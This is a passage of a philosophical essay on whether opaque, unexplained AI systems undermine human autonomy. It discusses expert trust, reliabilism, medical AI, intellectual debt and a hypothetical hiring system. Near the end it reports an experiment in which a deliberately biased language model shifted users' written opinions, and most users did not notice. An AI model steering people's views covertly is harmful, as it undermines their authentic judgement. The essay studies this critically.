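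People also lose these remedies if they don't notice they need them. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* suggests that people who overrate their understanding are unlikely to think experts know anything they don't, and may give an economist's view no more weight than a stranger's. They may think they are judging for themselves when they are repeating something they picked up from someone else.

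### When each expert has only a part

Hardwig's main example comes from particle physics, where 99 people signed a three-and-a-half-page article about short-lived particles. One of them, William Bugg, told him that preparing the equipment took about fifty person-years and collecting the data about fifty more. The physicists then split into five groups and measured 300,000 events to find 47 useful ones. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the article. None of them could have revised the theory in light of the result, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

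Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the group knows it and no member does. For an argument about control, which description is right matters less than whether someone who doubted a number could trace its source. In this case they could, by going from author to author, because each had evidence for part of the work. Keil describes the same arrangement in brain imaging, where most researchers have only a modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become results but have good reasons to trust the people who know. They are also good at deciding whom to ignore, such as astrologers, and when they don't need to ask an expert, as when a cell biologist sees that a cell is moving.

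The danger in such arrangements is often in how the parts fit together. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software gave figures for the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another team's software was written to use newton-seconds. Each team understood its own program, but nobody caught the mismatch in time. This was a small case of Winner's social complexity. Although understanding every part was not enough to foresee the failure, investigators found the cause within weeks because both programs had authors and a written specification stated which units to use. NASA could then correct the fault on later missions.

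Experts also understand less than laymen often assume. Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) that scientists may also overestimate how well they understand things, and Heck points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026) that scientific explanations are always incomplete, since no one can list every cause. If Premise 2 required complete understanding, no tool would meet it, not even a handsaw. The premise is plausible only if it requires enough understanding to foresee and correct the faults that matter, and a group of specialists can usually provide that for phones, cars and spacecraft.

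### Parts that nobody designed

Asking one expert after another works only if the last one knows the answer. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) explains why such an expert often exists for things people have designed but rarely for a trained neural network.

Flint uses "design" to mean building something from materials one understands. A carpenter putting up a shed knows that a length of timber will bear the load without bending, and doesn't need to know how the sawmill cut it. A programmer breaks a long program into functions and gives each a short description, so that she only has to remember what the function does. Flint calls such a description a helpful story if it is both simple and accurate. A car consists of an engine, a gearbox and other parts, each with its own story, and the engine's parts have their own stories too. Designers keep rearranging what they are building until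 a simple story is true of it, because otherwise they could not hold the work in their heads or divide it among colleagues. The explanation is a by-product of building things this way, and mechanics and inspectors can use it afterwards.

In search, people specify a measurable goal, and a computer tries enormous numbers of candidates and keeps those that score better. Training a neural network is a kind of search, since every adjustment of the weights produces a slightly different candidate. Nobody has to keep track of what the parts do during the search, and a candidate scores no better for having parts that a person could describe. Flint adds that the great majority of possible programs are a tangle. A process that doesn't select for clarity will therefore almost certainly produce a tangle, and even if it began with a tidy program, each step would probably make the program less tidy. Natural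 selection is also a search, which is why botanists still don't fully understand how trees work after centuries of study.

Flint concludes that nobody can properly trust a sophisticated product of search without taking it apart. He imagines a neural network that has learned to sort numbers and has passed every test. The tests can only have covered lists up to some length, and he would not stake lives on what the network does with a longer one. He notes that aviation regulators want to know how an aircraft's subsystems work as well as how the aircraft performed in trials.

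Sorting is an awkward example for him, though, because a few lines of ordinary code can check that a list is in order and still contains the same numbers. That check would catch every mistake the network made, without anyone understanding the network. Where such a check exists, people can correct errors without the understanding that Premise 2 requires. Nobody can write a similarly short program to check a medical diagnosis.

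People have also always depended on products of natural selection. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and managed it quite well by controlling warmth and time. That is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Premise 2. But bakers had many generations to learn how yeast behaves, and its behavior changed little. Developers now replace a neural network within months, and users then have to learn how the new one behaves.

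Search can produce models that people can read. Flint discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has computers search only among readable models, such as a short list of rules that predicts from someone's age and previous offences whether they will be arrested again. Rudin argues that many models usually perform almost equally well on a limited set of data, and that a readable one is likely to be among them. Her argument is more convincing for a table of criminal records than for photographs. Flint himself hoped to automate design, which he thought nobody yet knew how to do. Language models now write much ordinary software, divided into functions with descriptions. A programmer can read this software with some effort, though the language models themselves are still products of search.

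A user who goes from expert to expert asking about such a model ends with the people who trained it. They can say how often it goes wrong, and perhaps on which kinds of question, but seldom why it went wrong this time, whereas Weber's passenger could find out why the streetcar had stopped.

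## Can we know what an unexplained machine tells us?

Suppose a doctor uses a neural network to read scans, and it classifies a patient's lump as harmless. The doctor knows that the network has been right about 95 lumps in 100, but nobody can tell her what in the scan led to this result. She has a good reason to believe that the lump is harmless, but philosophers disagree about whether she knows it, and about how much that matters. The argument about autonomy depends on whether a track record can replace the understanding that Premise 2 requires.

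### Too many steps to check

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys described the problem for computer simulations, such as those used to forecast the weather. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". In a mathematical proof, these elements are the steps a reader must follow to accept the theorem. They differ between readers, because one person may need a step that another finds trivial.

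People can often remove this kind of opacity. A student who is lost in a proof on Monday may follow every line by Friday. But a process is what Humphreys called essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings because they involve too many calculations. A supercomputer can do a quadrillion calculations in a second, and a person who did one a second would need over thirty million years to repeat them. Sharing the work among colleagues, as the 99 particle physicists did, would hardly help.

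A person can understand why something happens without knowing every step of the calculation that predicts it. A meteorologist can't check the calculations behind a forecast of rain, but can explain it by pointing to an approaching cold front, because people wrote the model's equations and know what they stand for. A simulation can therefore be essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense and still be fairly easy to explain. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes an earlier book in which Humphreys attributed opacity to speed and suggested that a simulation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Slowing down a neural network would not make it transparent, since Lillicrap and Kording could inspect every calculation in theirs and still not explain it. Boge therefore counts not knowing what an AI system has learned as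 a further dimension of opacity.

### Trusting a track record

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that people can justifiably believe a computer simulation's result without knowing every step that produced it. If they had to know every step, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast. The paper starts from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. On this view, people were right to trust their eyes for thousands of years before anyone understood the retina. The paper's version for computers, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief based on a computer simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable.

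Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is a fluke. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works.

Someone still has to find out which machines are reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require this, since it allows a belief to be justified even if nobody has ever tested the process behind it. Durán and Formanek do require evidence of reliability, and they list four sources. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can check whether quite different models agree, as one team did with two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. They can look at past successes and failures. They can also ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert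 opinion weak on its own. Each of these methods has to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the checking ends. In practice it often ends with something people can observe directly, such as whether it rained.

Some of this evidence is hard to get for a neural network. Researchers verify a simulation by comparing the program with a written mathematical model, but nobody has written one for what a cat looks like. Durán (2025) nevertheless extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), the evidence in the newer version includes how well people designed and maintain a system, whether it draws on established science or expert assessment, and whether various communities have come to accept it. Acceptance is only as reliable as the tests behind it, so the case for trusting an unexplained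 network depends mostly on how well it has performed.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that scientists who rely on something they don't understand need to trust a colleague who does, and that no such colleague exists for neural networks. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers a counterexample in AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody fully understands it, but biologists have good grounds for using it. In 2020 the organisers of a blind test tested it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, and most of its predictions came close to the measurements. Hardwig's chain of people who believe one another has to end with someone who has the evidence, but that person can have measurements that support the network's predictions without understanding how the network works.

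### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. By 2019, for example, they had prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still weren't certain why it worked. That year the philosopher Alex London used this reliance to argue against people who want medical AI systems to explain themselves. He added that doctors' own judgements are often just as hard to explain, so people who demand explanations only from AI can be accused of a double standard.

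He also pointed out that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers had to stop the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

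London concluded that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. He wanted regulators to limit each medical AI system to the tasks on which it had proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. This fits modern medicine's ranking of evidence, which puts randomised trials at the top and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom, as *Epistemic authority and medical AI* notes.

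But the comparison with drugs has a weak point. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents London's argument alongside the rebuttal that drug trial results are often said to hold outside the trial, whereas a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. A lithium tablet contains the same substance everywhere, and human bodies differ only so much, but a new scanner or a different mix of patients can change a model's inputs in ways nobody thought to test. London foresaw some of this and wanted developers to test models on several data sets and hospitals to keep auditing them. That is good advice, but trust that depends on such checks is more local and temporary than trust in aspirin.

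### Right by luck

A system can have an excellent record for a bad reason. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model, based on real research, that detects Covid from chest X-rays. Its developers took the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The model did very well in tests, partly because the images in the two collections showed different amounts of space above the patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh compares such cases to a person who happens to look at a stopped clock when it shows the correct time. This person has a true belief and every reason to trust the clock, but doesn't know the time.

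Many philosophers say that safety is missing here. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that in every situation only slightly different from the real one, if the person still holds the belief, it is still true. The belief about the clock is unsafe, because anyone who looked a minute later would still have believed it was 8:14. An unsafe belief can come from a process with a very low error rate. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is right about 98 per cent of them, but it would have called those patients healthy even if they had been ill.

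Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opacity can deprive doctors of knowledge in much the same way. In their example, a doctor uses an opaque AI system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The system is reliable, and he has evidence that it is. They argue that he still doesn't know the prediction is correct, even when it is, because the system is opaque, such systems can malfunction, he can't check the output and the stakes are high. They rely on Safety*, a version of the safety condition which requires that the belief could not easily be false relative to the person's own perspective. The doctor's belief fails this condition because, as far as he can tell, a faulty system might have given him the same figure.

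Much depends on the phrase about perspective. If the system is working properly and the patient is typical, the doctor's belief may well be safe in the ordinary sense, since little could have made it false. Safety* also depends on possibilities he can't rule out, and one could object that this standard is too strict. A nurse using a digital thermometer can't see inside it and knows that thermometers sometimes break, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't know her patient has a fever.

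But she can take a second reading with another thermometer, or feel the patient's forehead. The doctor may have to wait ten years to find out whether the cancer comes back, and even then one patient's outcome can hardly show whether a predicted risk of 12 per cent was right. This suggests that his inability to check the system's answers does more damage than its opacity. If he could test them within the hour, as a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, it would matter much less that he couldn't explain them. An explanation would mainly give him another way to check.

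Vandenburgh argues that a doctor needs knowledge because people should not act on something, or stop looking into it, until they know it. In his example, a bus crashes in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses. The company is probably to blame, but a court should not hold it liable on that figure alone.

Doctors often can't wait for confirmation as a court can. If a doctor suspects bacterial meningitis, she gives antibiotics before the laboratory has confirmed it, because a delay could kill the patient. She is right to act on a probability, but she needs the probability for this particular patient, and a system's overall record may not give her that.

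### What 95 per cent leaves out

Suppose that nine in ten of the lumps the doctor's program examines are of common kinds, and that it gets 99 per cent of these right. The others are unusual, and it gets only 59 per cent of those right. Its overall accuracy is then 95 per cent.

| Kind of case | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Unusual | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

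If the doctor can't tell which kind she is looking at, and has nothing else to go on, she should be 95 per cent confident in each answer. She can expect about fifty mistakes in the next thousand cases and plan for them. She can also sensibly prefer the program to a colleague who is right 90 per cent of the time on the same cases. She can do all this without understanding the program, so a track record can provide some of the foresight that Premise 2 says only understanding can give.

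She can't work out which answers to doubt. Suppose she can send 100 of the 1,000 scans to a specialist who never makes a mistake. If she could recognise the unusual cases, she would send those, and the specialist would catch 41 of the 50 errors. If she has to choose at random, the specialist will catch about five, and she would have to send about 820 scans to catch 41. So she can foresee how many errors there will be but can do little to correct them, and Premise 1 requires her to be able to do both.

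She also cannot assume that the figure will hold elsewhere. If she moves to a hospital where half the cases are unusual, the program will be right only 79 per cent of the time, though nothing on her screen will look different. A patient with a rare condition may be an unusual case at every visit, and for him the accuracy is always 59 per cent. A warning on doubtful cases would help, but a radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Many systems do give a confidence score with each answer, but the score helps only if it falls when the program is more likely to be wrong.

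The doctor could solve much of this problem without learning how the program works. If the hospital sorted its past cases into common and unusual ones and measured the program's accuracy on each, she would only need to recognise which kind a new case was. But somebody first has to think of the right way to sort them, and few people would think to sort X-rays by the space above the shoulders. Even a rough look inside a model may suggest what to test. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may prevent them from working well on new cases or prevent clinicians and machines from making good decisions together, and the doctor here faces both dangers.

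Durán recounts that the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software allowed for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket began to break up and destroyed itself.

Humphreys later argued that a single serious enough error can be a reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the average. Durán illustrates this with a face recognition system that has always picked out the right suspect until it picks out an innocent person. Durán replies that such errors occur because one of the grounds for calling the system reliable was missing, incorrect or inadequate. Before Ariane 5 exploded, for example, nobody had properly checked the old software against the new flight path. This reply may save reliabilism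 as a theory, but it does little to help users, who may discover the missing check only after the system has failed.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026; a different Schmidt) say in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that assessing a system's reliability requires considering who is using it and what is at stake. An accuracy of 95 per cent is plenty for sorting holiday photographs but far too low for identifying murderers.

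A track record also applies to only one version of a system. After a year with the program, the doctor may have learned roughly where it goes wrong, but an update can move the errors. It might raise the overall accuracy to 96 per cent and still introduce mistakes in cases she had stopped checking. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem update opacity and finds that each proposed remedy has risks or serious limits. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, even the order in which a network receives its training examples can affect the result, so developers can hardly predict what retraining will change and can't easily warn her.

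### Intellectual debt

Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, argues that people take on an intellectual debt when they use an answer before anyone can explain it. As with a loan, they benefit now and may face consequences later. His main example is aspirin, which he says chemists discovered in 1897 and nobody explained until 1995. Others would date the explanation to 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. The later work showed in atomic detail how it does so, which means the explanation came in stages.

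Aspirin turned out to have effects that nobody had foreseen. Parents had given it to feverish children for generations before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. But explanations don't remove the need for tests. Knowledge of how aspirin works helped chemists design Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

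Zittrain thinks such debts are often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries more about machine learning, partly because people can exploit its hidden weaknesses. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recogniser classified it with complete confidence as guacamole. A good record offers little protection against this, because an attacker who could find the unusual cases that the doctor's program gets wrong would send it only those cases.

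He also worries about what happens when systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the cheapest copy of an ordinary used book about flies cost over $1.7 million on Amazon. Every day one seller set its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, and the rival set its own at about 127 per cent of the first seller's. Both prices therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day, which would take a $100 book past $1.7 million in six weeks. Both rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from the prices, which he could not have done if two neural networks had set them.

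The doctor's program shows why such debts compound. Suppose a second system uses its answers to recommend treatments, and is equally accurate on the same common and unusual cases. If a mistake by either system spoils the result, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the pair gets about 92 per cent of all cases right, compared with 95 per cent for each system alone. On the unusual cases, accuracy falls much further, from 59 per cent to about 35 per cent (59 per cent of 59 per cent).

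Real systems may do worse than this, because the second system may react unpredictably to mistakes that weren't in its training data. It may also have learned to compensate for the first system's mistakes, in which case correcting the first system will make the second less accurate. To explain a bad recommendation, someone would have to understand both systems and how each affects the other.

Zittrain compares this to drugs that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Ten drugs form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so nobody can test every pair, let alone every larger combination. Doctors discover many bad interactions only after the drugs are on sale. Each drug has a name and a leaflet, but people may forget that a larger system contains a machine learning model.

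His last worry is that nobody will try to clear these debts by finding the missing explanations. Companies hold much of the data and may be content with answers that work, while research funding that rewards answers may draw academics away from theory. He proposes a public balance sheet that records where society depends on unexplained answers, so that researchers can begin with the most dangerous ones and leave harmless ones, such as pizza recipes, unexplained. But if Lillicrap and Kording are right that some networks have no compact explanation, people may never be able to explain some of these answers, and will have to keep testing the systems for as long as they use them.

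## Does an accurate but unexplained system still reduce autonomy?

Suppose this testing shows that a system is accurate and fair, so that its mistakes are no longer much of a worry, even though nobody can explain it. According to Premise 1, people govern themselves only if they can foresee and correct the effects of the means they use. But if the effects are good anyway, it is not obvious why people need this ability. Someone with an excellent chauffeur, for example, gets where she wants to go without knowing how to drive.

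Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that even an accurate but unexplained system can reduce people's autonomy when it makes decisions that shape their lives. He is mainly concerned with the people subject to those decisions, such as job applicants, rather than the system's operators.

### The best hiring system in the world

Vaassen starts from a common account of causal explanation, in which one thing explains another if changing the first alone would change the second, or at least its chances. For example, a candidate's weak references explain why she didn't get a job if better references alone would have improved her chances. A system is opaque to her to the extent that she can't grasp explanations of this kind.

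This standard is fairly easy to meet. Someone who knows that turning a knob makes the radio louder can explain the volume in this sense without knowing any electronics. Similarly, references can explain a hiring program's result even if no line of the program mentions them, as long as changing the references changes the result.

People want explanations of decisions largely because explanations help them predict and influence what happens. A job candidate who knows she was rejected because of her references can expect similar employers to turn her down, and can look for better referees. If the system that rejected her is opaque to her, she lacks this knowledge, however accurate the system is.

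Vaassen connects this to autonomy by arguing that people plan for the decisions that matter to them. They study for the right degree, take up activities that build useful skills, and drive carefully, partly to keep their insurance premiums down. If they can't find out what counts in a decision, they can't prepare for it, so they have less control over how their lives go.

He tests this on an imagined system called GOV-1, which decides on all applications for government jobs using a questionnaire. It picks candidates at least as well as any team of people, any other program or any combination of the two. Applicants trust it, the government takes responsibility for the system's mistakes, and anyone can ask for a second decision made without AI. Most of the usual complaints about such systems therefore don't apply, but it remains unclear how GOV-1 weighs the applicants' answers.

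Suppose GOV-1 gives each applicant a score and accepts those with at least 70. Nora scores 64, but her letter says only that her application was unsuccessful. She asks for a second decision, and a human panel also rejects her. At university she had given up a post in the student union to take an extra maths course, because she assumed the government wanted people who were good with numbers. She now assumes her grades were too low. She spends six months retaking exams, applies again and scores 65.

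Suppose instead that the government had run her first questionnaire through GOV-1 several more times, changing one answer each time, and sent her the results.

| Change to Nora's application | Time it would take | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64 |
| Better exam grades | 6 months | 65 |
| Another maths course | 4 months | 64 |
| A year in the student union | 12 months | 67 |
| A term abroad | 5 months | 72 |

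Nora can see that a term abroad would probably get her the job, and she may decide to go. Or she may decide that the job isn't worth leaving a sick father or a band she plays in. She then ends up without a government job, just as she did when she knew nothing, but this time she has weighed the job against other things she cares about. She has gained some autonomy that a more accurate GOV-1 could not have given her.

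Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for an outcome if they don't know how to bring it about. Without the table, nobody could fairly tell Nora that she should have prepared better.

The table would be less useful if the government sent one to every applicant. Many of them would spend a term abroad, and the pass mark would have to rise because there would be no more jobs than before. The table could also go out of date if the developers retrain GOV-1 while Nora is away.

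One could also object that Nora lacks information, not autonomy. Vaassen discusses the philosopher John Christman, who holds that an autonomous person's desires must fit their rational beliefs, and that a rational belief can be false. Nora's belief about her grades was reasonable. Christman makes an exception for some beliefs based on a manipulator's distorted information, but nobody has manipulated Nora. Vaassen ultimately relies on the thought that it would be surprising if no lack of information could undermine autonomy. That is surely right, but it doesn't show that Nora's does. A farmer who can't foresee a late frost also lacks information that matters to his plans, and few people would say that this undermines his autonomy.

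Nora's case differs from the farmer's because her ignorance results from other people's choices. The government chose GOV-1 and could have tested it for her. If the government chose applicants by lottery instead, they would have no influence, but they would know this and could spend the year on something else. Under GOV-1, Nora could do something to improve her chances, but she wastes six months because she can't find out what it is.

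Strictly speaking, GOV-1 is the government's means, not Nora's. Her means are her courses, her grades and her time, and because of GOV-1 she can't foresee what they will achieve. Read this way, Premise 1 applies to her, and GOV-1's accuracy doesn't help her meet its requirement.

### Are human judges any easier to understand?

A human panel might have turned Nora down for reasons its members could not have stated correctly. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who want to see the inner workings of algorithms are asking for something no human decision-maker provides. They cite a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young applicant than for an unshaven one. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and search for a precedent afterwards. Appeal courts are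 reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, even though the judge may be unable to say much about how they formed it.

Even when people give reasons, the reasons may be worthless. In a 1978 study that Zerilli and colleagues describe, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if that person gave a reason, even if it was only "because I have to make copies".

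People seem to worry less about unexplained decisions when a human makes them. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who attribute the difference to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. This seems related to the illusion that makes people overestimate how well they understand zips.

Vaassen can accept all of this. A panel that gives no reasons leaves Nora as uninformed as GOV-1 does, and he applies no double standard because his argument requires the same explanation in both cases. Zerilli and colleagues also support some kind of right to an explanation, but they want algorithmic decisions to come with the sort of reasons that people give each other, such as which factors counted and how much.

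Vaassen would sometimes ask for more than that. Members of a panel may mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names without intending or knowing it. Their stated reasons would leave this out, but anyone could discover it by sending the panel similar applications under different names. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with American employers and found that applicants with white-sounding names got more callbacks.

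Some philosophers think a double standard is justified. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, point out that engineers can inspect and redesign an algorithm far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. Since people have more control over algorithms, they also have more responsibility for them. A Boeing 737 Max crashed on a Lion Air flight, killing 189 people, after its flight software relied heavily on a single sensor that sent a false reading. An engineer who knew only that the software "believed" the nose was too high and so pushed it down would not know what to fix.

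This is a good argument about what engineers need, but Nora isn't trying to repair GOV-1. A second argument from Günther and Kasirzadeh is more relevant to her. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a combination of pixel values that matches no concept people have. Any explanation in ordinary words would then be an approximation, and nobody could be sure it was faithful. Nora's table avoids this problem because people understand the questions on the questionnaire, and anyone with access to GOV-1 can rerun it to check the scores. If GOV-1 judged applicants from video recordings, telling her what to change would be much harder.

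Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that human decision-makers are opaque in much the same way from person to person and over time, whereas AI systems differ widely and change fast. Hill is thinking mostly of greater dangers than a lost job, including new and well-hidden forms of discrimination, but the point applies to Nora too. She has lived among people all her life, so she has a rough idea of what a panel will like, even if no panel could properly explain its decisions. She has no comparable experience with GOV-1, which might give weight to things that nobody would think relevant. Bonezzi's research suggests that she may overrate her understanding of panels, but she can predict them fairly well without understanding them. So the same lack of explanation can do her more harm when a machine decides, and saying so doesn't hold machines to a higher standard.

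### How much explanation is enough?

Zerilli and colleagues reproduce four kinds of explanation that a car insurer might give a driver who has not qualified for its cheapest rate. The insurer could tell her that she would have qualified if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. It could list the factors that counted for and against her. It could say that 31 per cent of drivers in her age group qualify, or describe a similar customer who went on to have an accident. None of these requires anyone to look inside the model. The first is more useful to the driver than the last because it tells her about something she can change.

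More detail about a decision would not necessarily help a rejected applicant. Vaassen imagines one who learns that her application activated node 64879508, which activated one further node and inhibited another. This causal explanation is accurate but useless to anyone who doesn't know what the nodes do.

He thinks applicants need to know about patterns that hold across a wide range of cases. Everyone would need to know if almost nobody without a degree got a job, but hardly anyone would need to know if a username without digits raised the chances of one small group of lawyers by 0.02 per cent and made no difference to anybody else. People also need several options, because the easiest change for one person may be impossible for another. Some mortgage applicants, for example, could find a better-paid job more easily than they could move to another area.

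Laypeople may not be able to use such explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites Grote and Paulo's argument that interpreting them correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people can't be expected to have. This seems too pessimistic about a table with five rows, but it is more convincing where changes interact, for example if a term abroad helped only applicants who already spoke a second language. Legal scholars have a similar worry about any right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an accurate account means little to someone who can't use it to contest or correct a decision.

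If a coarse explanation is enough for Nora, Premise 2 is too strong in her case. She needs reliable information about what would change the result, and the government can get it by testing GOV-1 from the outside, even if nobody ever works out what happens inside the network.

### Reasons to leave people in the dark

Explaining how a system makes decisions may make it less accurate, because people will change their behaviour to get the result they want. Vaassen imagines that GOV-1 gives a lot of weight to membership of a debating club, and that applicants find this out. Suppose the club has 100 members, 60 of whom would make good officials. Another 200 students then join to improve their applications, but only 40 of them would make good officials. Membership is now a less reliable sign of a good candidate, because the share of members who would make good officials has fallen from 60 per cent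 to about 33 per cent.

How much gaming matters depends on what people have to do to raise their scores. If Nora goes abroad and learns a language that government officials need, the government should be pleased, even if she went only for the score. But a student who joins a debating club for the score and sits at the back learns very little. So the danger of gaming is largely a reason not to rely on signs that are easy to fake. Secrecy also offers limited protection, since coaching firms can compare the results of hundreds of clients and sell what they find to families who can pay.

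Vaassen also worries that openness would help the wealthy. If expensive private universities improved people's chances, for instance, only some families could afford to act on that information. But those families would probably choose such universities anyway, and if the rule is public, other people can at least object to it.

His last worry is harder to answer. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may end up using only reasons that outsiders can appreciate. Similarly, if GOV-1 picks better candidates because it uses patterns too complicated for people to follow, a government that insists on simple explanations might have to accept worse officials.

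Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but argues that leaving decisions unexplained can sometimes be justified because opaque systems are often the most efficient way to distribute goods and services. Lara's opponents regard unexplained decisions about important matters as an attack on people's dignity.

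The allocation of donated kidneys might be a case where Lara is right. Suppose an opaque system matches kidneys to patients so well that the kidneys last two years longer, on average, than under the best rule anyone can explain. The match depends mostly on things like blood group and tissue type, which patients can't change, so an explanation would do little to help them plan. They would still want to know roughly how long they would wait, but the hospital could estimate that from past cases. The same patients who go without an explanation also get kidneys that last longer.

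It is harder to justify leaving Nora without an explanation. She could have acted on one, and the public gets most of the benefit of better officials while she bears the burden. The government could also have produced her table without making GOV-1 simpler. The government might have good reasons to keep parts of the rule secret, but she would still have lost some autonomy.

### When the user makes the decision

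Doctors, judges and hiring managers increasingly use AI systems to help them make decisions about other people. Buijsman and colleagues ask how this affects the professionals' autonomy within a domain, meaning their ability to govern their own actions in one area of skill or expertise. A doctor can lose some of this autonomy in diagnosis and still run the rest of her life as well as before. Like autonomy in general, it requires competence and authenticity. Competence here means being able to make informed judgements in the domain, and authenticity means that the values she applies there are her own.

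On competence, Buijsman and colleagues argue that without warning signs, some users rely on an AI system too much and others too little. They add that skills may fade if people stop using them, which makes errors even harder to catch.

The argument about competence weakens as the system becomes more accurate. If a diagnostic program never made a mistake, a doctor who could no longer spot its mistakes would have lost nothing she needed for diagnosis. Real programs still make some mistakes, and the argument mostly concerns those.

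Even an accurate system reduces a doctor's autonomy if she isn't free to disagree with it. NarxCare, a system used in the United States, predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted to them. It uses the patient's record of medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who learns that the painkillers were for a pet has a good reason to discount the warning. But according to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licences or even face prosecution. A doctor may therefore know why the system is wrong and still not dare to act on it. Making the system completely transparent wouldn't give her back control, because the threat comes from the rules around it.

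The authenticity argument is that people may pick up values from a system without noticing. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote short posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased towards one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to lean the same way as the model. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

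Buijsman and colleagues also cite Vicente and Matute, who had people classify medical images with help from a biased AI system. The participants made more errors than a group without help, both while using the system and after the researchers took it away. This suggests that a system's influence can outlast its use, but misclassifying an image is a failure of competence rather than a change in values.

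Even the social media experiment is limited evidence, because it measured opinions on one topic shortly after a single session. People also pick up opinions from newspapers and friends without noticing, and few would conclude that these opinions can't be their own. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, but propose that, at a minimum, the person must be able in principle to become aware of it. Most participants in the experiment didn't notice the bias, but they might well have if someone had pointed it out.

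Still, this worry doesn't shrink as systems become more accurate. Researchers can measure how often a program is right about lumps, but no measurement could establish whether it is right about social media being good or bad for society. A change in someone's values may also be hard to reverse. A doctor who notices that her diagnoses have got worse can practise diagnosing without the program, but someone whose values have shifted will judge the shift by her new values and may see nothing wrong with it.

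### Which losses are worth it?

Buijsman and colleagues think that depending on technology often reduces people's autonomy in one task but increases it overall, because it helps them achieve larger goals. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because most people learned arithmetic first and kept a feel for numbers. Calculators are also very reliable, and a serious error is usually easy to spot, as when someone types an extra zero and the weekly shopping comes to £800. AI systems are less reliable and their errors are harder to see, so people who use them for important decisions have more reason to keep practising without them.

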